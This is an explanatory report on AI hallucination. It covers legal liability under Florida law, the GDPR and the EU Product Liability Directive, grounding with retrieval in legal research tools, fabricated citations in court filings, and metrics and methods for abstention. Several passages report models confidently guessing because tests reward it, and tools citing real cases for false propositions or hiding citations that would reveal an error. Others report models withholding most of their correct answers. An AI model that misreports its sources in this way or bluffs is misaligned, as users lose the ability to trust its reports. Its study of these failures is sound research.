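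Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. OpenAI can argue that a phrase like "Ph.D. level experts" is puffery, meaning vague praise that no reasonable person takes literally, although that argument would not work for a specific figure like Workado's 98%. OpenAI can also point to the notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. Florida would answer that a notice people see after they start using a product does not correct the advertisement that persuaded them to try it. The allegation about health care seems the strongest, because those advertisements promote a specific use in which a wrong answer can injure someone. If Florida proves that OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive, the penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

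### The European duty to keep personal data accurate

In the European Union, a person can object to a false statement about them without proving defamation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. Unlike a defamation claim, a data protection complaint does not require that anyone other than the claimant has read the statement.

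noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has used this duty against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block information about the person in response to certain prompts, but not the date alone.

The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story had the correct number and sex of his children and the correct home town, so someone who knew him might have believed it. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model.

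The GDPR judges accuracy in relation to the purpose of the data, so a developer can argue that a language model is meant to produce probable text, not to keep records about people. Britain's data protection regulator, which applies a similar law, accepts that a model for creative writing needs less accuracy than one that people use as a source of facts. The developer's argument is therefore weaker for a chatbot that answers questions about real people. A task force of European data protection authorities noted in May 2024 that users are likely to take ChatGPT's output as factual. It concluded that warning them about errors is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

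The GDPR allows compensation for financial loss and distress, and fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The regulation protects only information about living people, so it would not usually cover an invented court decision. A fabricated article under a real scholar's name is different because it misstates what that person wrote.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules it replaces still apply to earlier ones. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proving this too difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has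 shown to be likely. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use.

These rules cover only death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. They exclude property and data used only for professional purposes, and companies cannot claim.

| What happens after a wrong answer | Type of loss covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient takes a dangerous dose and is injured | Yes |
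| The same patient loses wages while recovering | Yes, because the loss follows from the injury |
| A homeowner follows wrong repair instructions and ruins a boiler | Yes |
| A law firm follows wrong computer instructions and loses its files | No, because it uses them professionally |
| A passenger pays too much for a flight | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A client loses a case over a fabricated citation | No, because the loss is purely financial |

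The directive's preamble confirms that purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. A lawyer who pays a fine for citing invented cases, or a client who loses a claim because of them, must therefore rely on national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

Even an injured patient may have trouble showing that a wrong answer is a product defect. The preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column recommended grated horseradish for pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed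 the advice injured her foot.

A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information of the same kind. An injured user could reply that a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, while the horseradish advice was unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object. The user's argument seems better, particularly for software sold to give medical advice, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a hallucination.

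American courts face a similar question. Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is a defective product, but its claims concern self-harm, violence and addiction more than inaccurate answers. In separate lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

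## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent false answers, and many rely on grounding, which means making a model answer from documents supplied or retrieved at the time of the question. The usual form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Tests show that RAG reduces hallucinations, although some sellers of legal research tools have promised that it avoids or eliminates them. Many of the remaining errors come with a link to a real document.

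Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare RAG to an open-book exam. Without retrieval, a model has to rely on what it retained from training, which is unreliable for obscure cases and useless for new ones. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a law school exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied a doctrine that the US Supreme Court had abandoned the month after the model's training data ended. A search of a current database would probably have found the newer decision.

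### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose a lawyer asks whether California police can search a car without a warrant to find the driver's identification. The state's Supreme Court allowed limited searches of this kind in *In re Arturo D.* (2002), but overruled that decision in *People v. Lopez* (2019). The correct answer is now no, unless the police have another ground for the search. A RAG system takes seven steps to answer the question, and each can introduce an error.

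The system first splits its documents into passages, because whole court opinions are too long to compare with a question. The *Lopez* opinion describes the *Arturo D.* rule before rejecting it. If the split falls between the description and the rejection, one passage will state the old rule with no sign that the court overruled it.

Retrieved documents can also be false. When Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his decision in *Mata*, the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first loaded its full text and added links to other invented cases, according to UNC Law Library. The databases corrected this within days. Both now put a warning on any decision that discusses invented citations, and by June 2026 Lexis had 889 such decisions.

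Next, the system indexes the passages so it can find them quickly. Many systems use a separate model to turn each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. A good index also records the court, the date and whether a later decision overruled the case. Without that last detail, a search could return *Arturo D.* with no sign that *Lopez* overruled it.

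To search, the system turns the lawyer's question into an embedding too, and compares it with the passages, often with this formula:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is the passage's. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists are in exact proportion. A passage can score high by resembling the question without answering it, so the search can miss the right case. The word "identification", for example, might bring up cases about witnesses identifying suspects. Magesh and colleagues saw a similar mistake when they asked Lexis+ AI, a RAG tool from LexisNexis, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. Follow-up questions are harder still, because a question like "What about a passenger's bag?" means little by itself.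 In a 2025 study of legal conversations, described by LLRX, systems found at best 33% of the relevant material.

The system then ranks the results and keeps the top few. *Arturo D.* was the law in California for 17 years, so the collection probably contains many passages that closely match the question and state the old rule. If *Lopez* ranks below the cut-off, the model receives only overruled law.

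The retrieved passages go into the prompt with the question and, usually, an instruction to answer only from them. The model may not follow that instruction. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model can stay closer to its training data than to the retrieved text. If a rule has changed, for example, the model may have seen the old version far more often in training than the new one. Irrelevant passages in the prompt also tend to make answers worse.

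Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model can misread it. A passage from *Lopez* might set out the prosecution's argument for keeping the old rule, and the model might report this as the court's decision. Westlaw's tool made that kind of error about *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over the online game Second Life. It reported that the court had recognised players' intellectual property rights, but the passage only described what the defendant company had announced.

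Finally, the system attaches citations, either as the model writes or in a separate pass afterwards. Suppose the answer correctly states the *Lopez* rule and adds, also correctly, that officers at the border can search cars without a warrant. If the system cites *Lopez* for the sentence about the border, that sentence is misgrounded, because the case concerned an ordinary traffic stop.

When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, it presented the *Arturo D.* rule as current law and cited *Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*, as support. The researchers could see which documents the tool had retrieved but not which passages had reached the model, so they could not tell which step had failed.

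### The Stanford test of legal research tools

That error comes from the best-known test of commercial legal RAG tools, which researchers mostly at Stanford published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. Of the 202 questions they wrote or collected, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions afterwards to make the tools look bad.

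Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They classed refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete. They required the cited source to be law that applied, so an answer that relied on an overruled case counted as a hallucination. Computer scientists often use a looser definition, calling an answer grounded if it agrees with the retrieved documents, even when those documents are the wrong ones.

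| Tool | What it searches | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes and commentary | March–April | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and regulations | May | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Practice guides by the company's own lawyers | March–April | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

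Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also makes Ask Practical Law AI. Across all questions, this tool hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

GPT-4, answering without a search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The researchers had told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it abstain less often and so made the legal tools look better by comparison. Even so, when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The test is therefore good evidence that RAG can help, as it did in Lexis+ AI, but not that every RAG product is safer than a general chatbot.

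The causes of hallucination differed between tools, and a single answer could have more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. Westlaw's tool made mistakes that better search would not fix. In one answer, it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. In another, it stated that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

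Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer contains more claims, and one false claim is enough for the whole answer to count as hallucinated. This may explain part of the difference in their hallucination rates, but a lawyer who relies on the longer answer still has to find the error.

The grading required legal judgment. A fourth evaluator regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with those grades 85.4% of the time. With 202 questions, chance could also move each rate by about five or six percentage points in either direction.

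### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that it had not built Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions its guides did not cover. That design explains the many incomplete answers but not the false ones. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" without acknowledging that he meant the Westlaw tool, which they had not tested.

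The two sides disagree about why the Westlaw tool was missing from the first results. Magesh and colleagues write that the company refused three requests for access and agreed only after they had released their results. The company says it provided access in the days before publication. The researchers then tested the tool, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

Mike Dahn, the executive quoted in the study, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed an accuracy of about 90%. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely ask. This is a fair objection to treating 33% as the error rate in daily use, and the researchers say that they chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate that rate. But Dahn's reply did not include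 the company's questions, so readers can't check the 90%. Even at that accuracy, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is far from "nearly zero" hallucinations unless the term covers only invented sources.

LexisNexis uses "hallucination" in that narrow sense. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company welcomed its lead over its rival and explained that it promised "not perfection", but that all linked citations would be free of hallucination. Linking to a real document is enough to keep that promise. Magesh and colleagues point out that even a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question would keep it.

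LexisNexis also said it had already released an improved version. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recommends reading the study with caution because it tested older products. Lexis launched its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal that August. The rates of 17% and 33% therefore apply to tools from spring 2024, although courts and researchers still quote them as if they were current.

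### Newer tests of legal tools

Independent results for the current Westlaw and Lexis tools are hard to find. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) in July 2025 on about 200 research questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

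Lawyers working without AI scored 69% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, while the AI products scored 74% to 78%. The products' lead was therefore smaller than it appears when the lawyers' combined score is compared with the products' accuracy figures. All but one of the participants, including the lawyers, did worse on questions about the law of more than one state.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the benchmark included none of the market leaders. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, so its published results may favour products whose makers expected to do well. It also had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

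Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight researcher-built systems that combined two search methods with four language models. The systems answered 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code in French. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%.

The search method made a large difference, but which method was better depended on the model. When GPT-5 answered questions on the GDPR, 20.1% of its answers contained a hallucination after a keyword search, compared with 36.2% after a search by embeddings. With the older GPT-4, the figures were 30.9% after a keyword search and 20.1% after a search by embeddings. A company therefore can't assume that the best search method for one model will be the best for another.

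These rates also depend on whether the researchers counted claims or answers. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims in each answer about the GDPR. Across all its answers, 1.5% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one such claim. A lawyer who relies on a whole answer needs the second figure. Das and colleagues also give a "strict" rate that counts only contradicted claims. It should be lower than the main rate, but for several systems it is higher, so it is hard to interpret.

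Studies differ on how well AI systems handle questions with false premises. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool often corrected the user's mistake, and accuracy was highest on these questions. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions written by legal experts. Both tests contained few such questions, and they used different systems, so a lawyer should not count on a tool to notice a mistaken assumption.

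### United States v. Farris

A lawyer's use of one of the newer tools led to a published Sixth Circuit ruling in April 2026, *United States v. Farris* (2026). The lawyer, who was court-appointed, was appealing the longer sentence his client had received for leading others in drug trafficking. The federal appeals judges became suspicious when they saw that the file name of his main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results", since CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform.

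The lawyer admitted that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours but did not properly check its authorities. The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations did not appear in any of them, and the judges could not find similar words anywhere else.

The brief also misstated two decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had ruled for the defendant only because of how the trial judge had counted the participants in the crime. The brief used an invented quotation to suggest that there was no evidence the defendant had supervised anyone, though he had admitted doing so.

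The judges wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer. They refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him, and sent the opinion to disciplinary officials. They also cited the Stanford study as a warning that tools from trusted legal publishers can produce errors.

*Farris* shows that a draft from a legal publisher's AI platform can contain invented quotations, but it doesn't explain why. The opinion does not mention whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw's cases while drafting or relied only on the uploaded documents and the model's training. If it didn't search them, the case is not evidence about RAG. A lawyer who sees the Westlaw name may not know whether the tool searched for cases before answering.

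The problem has continued. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Links from chatbots that search the web

General chatbots now search the web too, and many of their answers contain links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited in answers to 100 research questions. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of web pages.

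By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were hallucinated, depending on the system. The archive is incomplete, so some of these links may have pointed to real pages that disappeared before anyone saved them. But for four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. This suggests that the models made up the addresses, because a search would normally have returned at least a few pages that had once existed.

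Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Together they hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary chatbots with search. But almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which hallucinated 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary chatbots. The result is therefore better evidence of a problem with Google's agent than with deep research agents generally.

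How often links fail can depend as much on the subject as on the system. In a separate test of three models, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health and medicine did not work, compared with 4.0% of its links on mathematics. The broken links include links to real pages that have since moved or closed.

A working link may not support the sentence beside it. Rao and colleagues, who did not test this themselves, cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

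The start-up Oumi found a similar problem in a more recent analysis of Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). With the Gemini 3 model, 91% of the overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not back up 56% of the correct ones.

These figures imply that about 51% of all the overviews were correct but unsupported by their links, 40% were correct and supported, and 9% were wrong. The error rate is 9% if only accuracy counts, but it could be as high as 60% under the definition that Magesh and colleagues used for legal tools, which also counts correct answers with unsuitable sources. The second rate would be lower if some of the links were only suggestions for further reading. The Decoder does not explain how Oumi judged support.

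Links to pages that don't support the answer make wrong answers harder to find. If the linked pages fail to support most of the correct answers, a lack of support is a poor sign that an answer is false, and the reader has to search again.

### Why grounded errors take longer to check

Grounding seems to replace many invented sources with errors about real ones. No study has measured this change directly, but most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues collected from the legal tools involve real cases and statutes, as do the errors in *Farris*. A lawyer can expose an invented case like *Varghese* with a quick search for its name, but has to read the opinion in *Lopez* to catch an answer that cites it for the rule it overruled.

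Thomson Reuters argues that users can typically spot inaccurate answers quickly by following the links and using KeyCite, Westlaw's service that flags cases that are no longer good law. That should work when the answer cites an overruled case directly, but less well when it cites a valid case that describes an overruled one. In a trial question before the main Stanford test, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated legal standard for abortion cases and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That decision was still valid, and Lexis marked it with a positive symbol, but the standard it described came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

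A tool that hides overruled cases can make its answers even harder to check. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. Readers then saw the false statement without the citation that would have shown it was wrong.

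A lawyer can also read every cited case and still miss the decisive one. If the search for the California question finds only *Arturo D.* and older decisions that applied it, each citation will match its sentence. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a test should examine how each important claim relates to the authority the system omitted, as well as the authority it cited. This is a sensible standard for law, where one newer decision can change the answer, but applying it requires someone to research the question independently.

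Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every claim by hand can use up much of the time the tool saved. There is some evidence that users still save time overall. LLRX describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks with a RAG tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model without RAG, or with no AI. Both tools made the students much more productive. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more.

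## Evaluating models and checking single answers

A company that wants fewer hallucinations can test several models and choose the one that makes the fewest errors. It can also check each answer before anyone uses it. Testing a model on thousands of questions gives an error rate, but it can't show whether a particular answer is wrong. Checking a single answer requires evidence about that answer, such as whether the model repeats it when asked again or whether the case it cites exists.

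### Choosing a measure

Accuracy is the number of right answers as a share of all questions, and the error rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions. When a model can decline to answer, the two no longer add up to 100%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from an independent firm, uses a different measure, which it calls the hallucination rate:

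hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate describes what the model does when it can't give the correct answer. Suppose three models take the same 100 questions and give no partly correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | 14 | 20 | 5 |
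| Declined | 6 | 30 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Error rate | 14% | 20% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate | 70% | 40% | 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 15% | 29% | 20% |

Each of the four measures ranks the models differently. Model A has the highest hallucination rate, yet its answers are the most likely to be right. It answers so many questions correctly that only 20 are left in the rate's denominator, and it guesses on most of those.

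A reader who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the last row. A hospital whose staff can deal with declined questions might care more about the error rate, because it shows how many false statements reach the wards. The hallucination rate is the best guide to how readily a model declines to answer rather than giving a false answer, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will meet one.

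### Scores in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and models answer them without searching the web. Among leading models, the hallucination rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis published the GPT-6.2 Astra figure in November.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%. It also had the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to Astra's. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% means that it gave at most four wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

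A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. In September, Artificial Analysis found that a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the previous version of the test, at 1%.

Hallucination rates have fallen at some companies. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gave rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. At that time, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, without a loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a rate of 59%, but this was on the revised test, which dropped questions that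 had become too easy, so it doesn't establish that the newer model guesses more.

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same afternoon. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis's rate for GPT-6 Astra was 51%, so the two organisations cannot have been measuring the same thing. A buyer could not tell which model hallucinates less by comparing OpenAI's 2% with Gemini's 4%.

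### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on any test scored this way.

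A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is more than zero only if p(1 + L) is greater than L. The model should therefore answer only if p is above the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift.

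"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten tests that appear on popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10. An honest "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

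Some leaderboards have begun to count errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the firm's overall index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on avoiding hallucination. Under these weights, a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gains from one more guess only if that guess is more than about two-thirds likely to be right. But another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions that still rewards guessing.

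### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule alongside the question, because a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't disclosed to it. Under one rubric, declining might earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Under another, there might be no penalty, so the model should make its best guess.

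They tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method has a model answer each question twice and judge whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. Four models answered all the SimpleQA questions with and without this check, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

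| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

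The check lowered every model's accuracy when no rule was stated, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every threshold.

At zero penalty, abstaining would be pointless, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in accuracy there come from a second attempt at the question, not from abstention. The gains with a penalty are therefore better evidence for the proposal.

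All four models were also overconfident. Without the check, each scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so a program that always declined to answer would have scored higher.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

An open rubric can control abstention only if the model responds to the threshold it states. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Moon then added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%.

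The threshold had almost no effect. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the stricter threshold made the models abstain less, by 5.5 percentage points. One version was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, for example by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one.

These models might have understood the rule but not known how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Some relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate the cause.

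Moon's results come from small models, whereas the four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment generally abstained more as the threshold rose, so open rubrics may work better with frontier models. But a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is adjusting to the stakes, since a change of wording can produce it. Adding "answer only if you are 90% sure" to a prompt does not guarantee that nine in ten of the answers will be right.

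### Training and prompting for abstention

Developers can train a model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and train a separate program to decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on trivia questions, and averaged the results over thresholds of 65% and 85%. With only the threshold in its prompt, the original model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones per 100 questions. A filter based on the model's own confidence, adjusted to match how often it was right, reduced this to 16 right and 5 wrong. A trained selector, which reads the question and the proposed answer, showed 26 right and 4 wrong.

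Training the model itself by reinforcement learning gave results that varied from run to run, partly because of how rewards are compared. The model produces several responses to a question, and training strengthens those that earn higher rewards than the others. If none of the responses is an abstention, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences between rewards stay the same and the model learns nothing about the threshold.

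Moon also trained a model to abstain, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 93%. Training had apparently made abstention depend more on the form of the prompt than on the model's knowledge.

Prompting takes fewer resources than training but can produce too much abstention. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about little-known facts and let them decline. The researchers then made the models guess at every question they had declined, to measure how many right answers had been withheld. When GPT-5 mini was told to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. With the same instruction, a small Llama model declined nearly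 every question.

Their own method asks the model to state its confidence, tells it the reward for each outcome, and adds principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With GPT-5 mini, the method withheld fewer right answers, but ranking answers by stated confidence alone worked slightly better. On average across three models, the full method separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence alone.

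### Asking the model again

A model that invents a birthday tends to give a different date each time it is asked, so software can look for made-up answers by repeating the question. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several more passages on the same subject and checks whether they agree with the original. It needs no database and no access to the model's internals.

A simple comparison of wording would treat "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

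semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. Ten answers that split by meaning into groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03, and ten that all differ in meaning have an entropy of 2.30. The software flags an answer when the entropy is above a chosen limit. A lower limit catches more errors but also flags more correct answers.

The scores Kalai and colleagues published for their experiment with no rule stated can be used to calculate how well a simple agreement check performs. At a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score. The table compares the check with the prompting methods, although the two studies used different questions.

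| Method | Model | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers must agree | Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Two answers must agree | GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Two answers must agree | Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Two answers must agree | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | Kalai and colleagues |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | GPT-5 mini | 88% | 53% | Zong and colleagues |
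| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47% | 16% | Zong and colleagues |
| Ranking by stated confidence | GPT-5 mini | 66% | 18% | Zong and colleagues |
| Full I-CALM prompt | GPT-5 mini | 64% | 19% | Zong and colleagues |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the agreement check reduced wrong answers from 28 per 100 questions to 9, but it also removed 10 right answers. About 13% of the remaining answers were wrong. The check caught a smaller share of Claude Opus 4.5's errors, probably because Claude had already declined about a third of the questions, presumably the ones on which its answers would have varied most.

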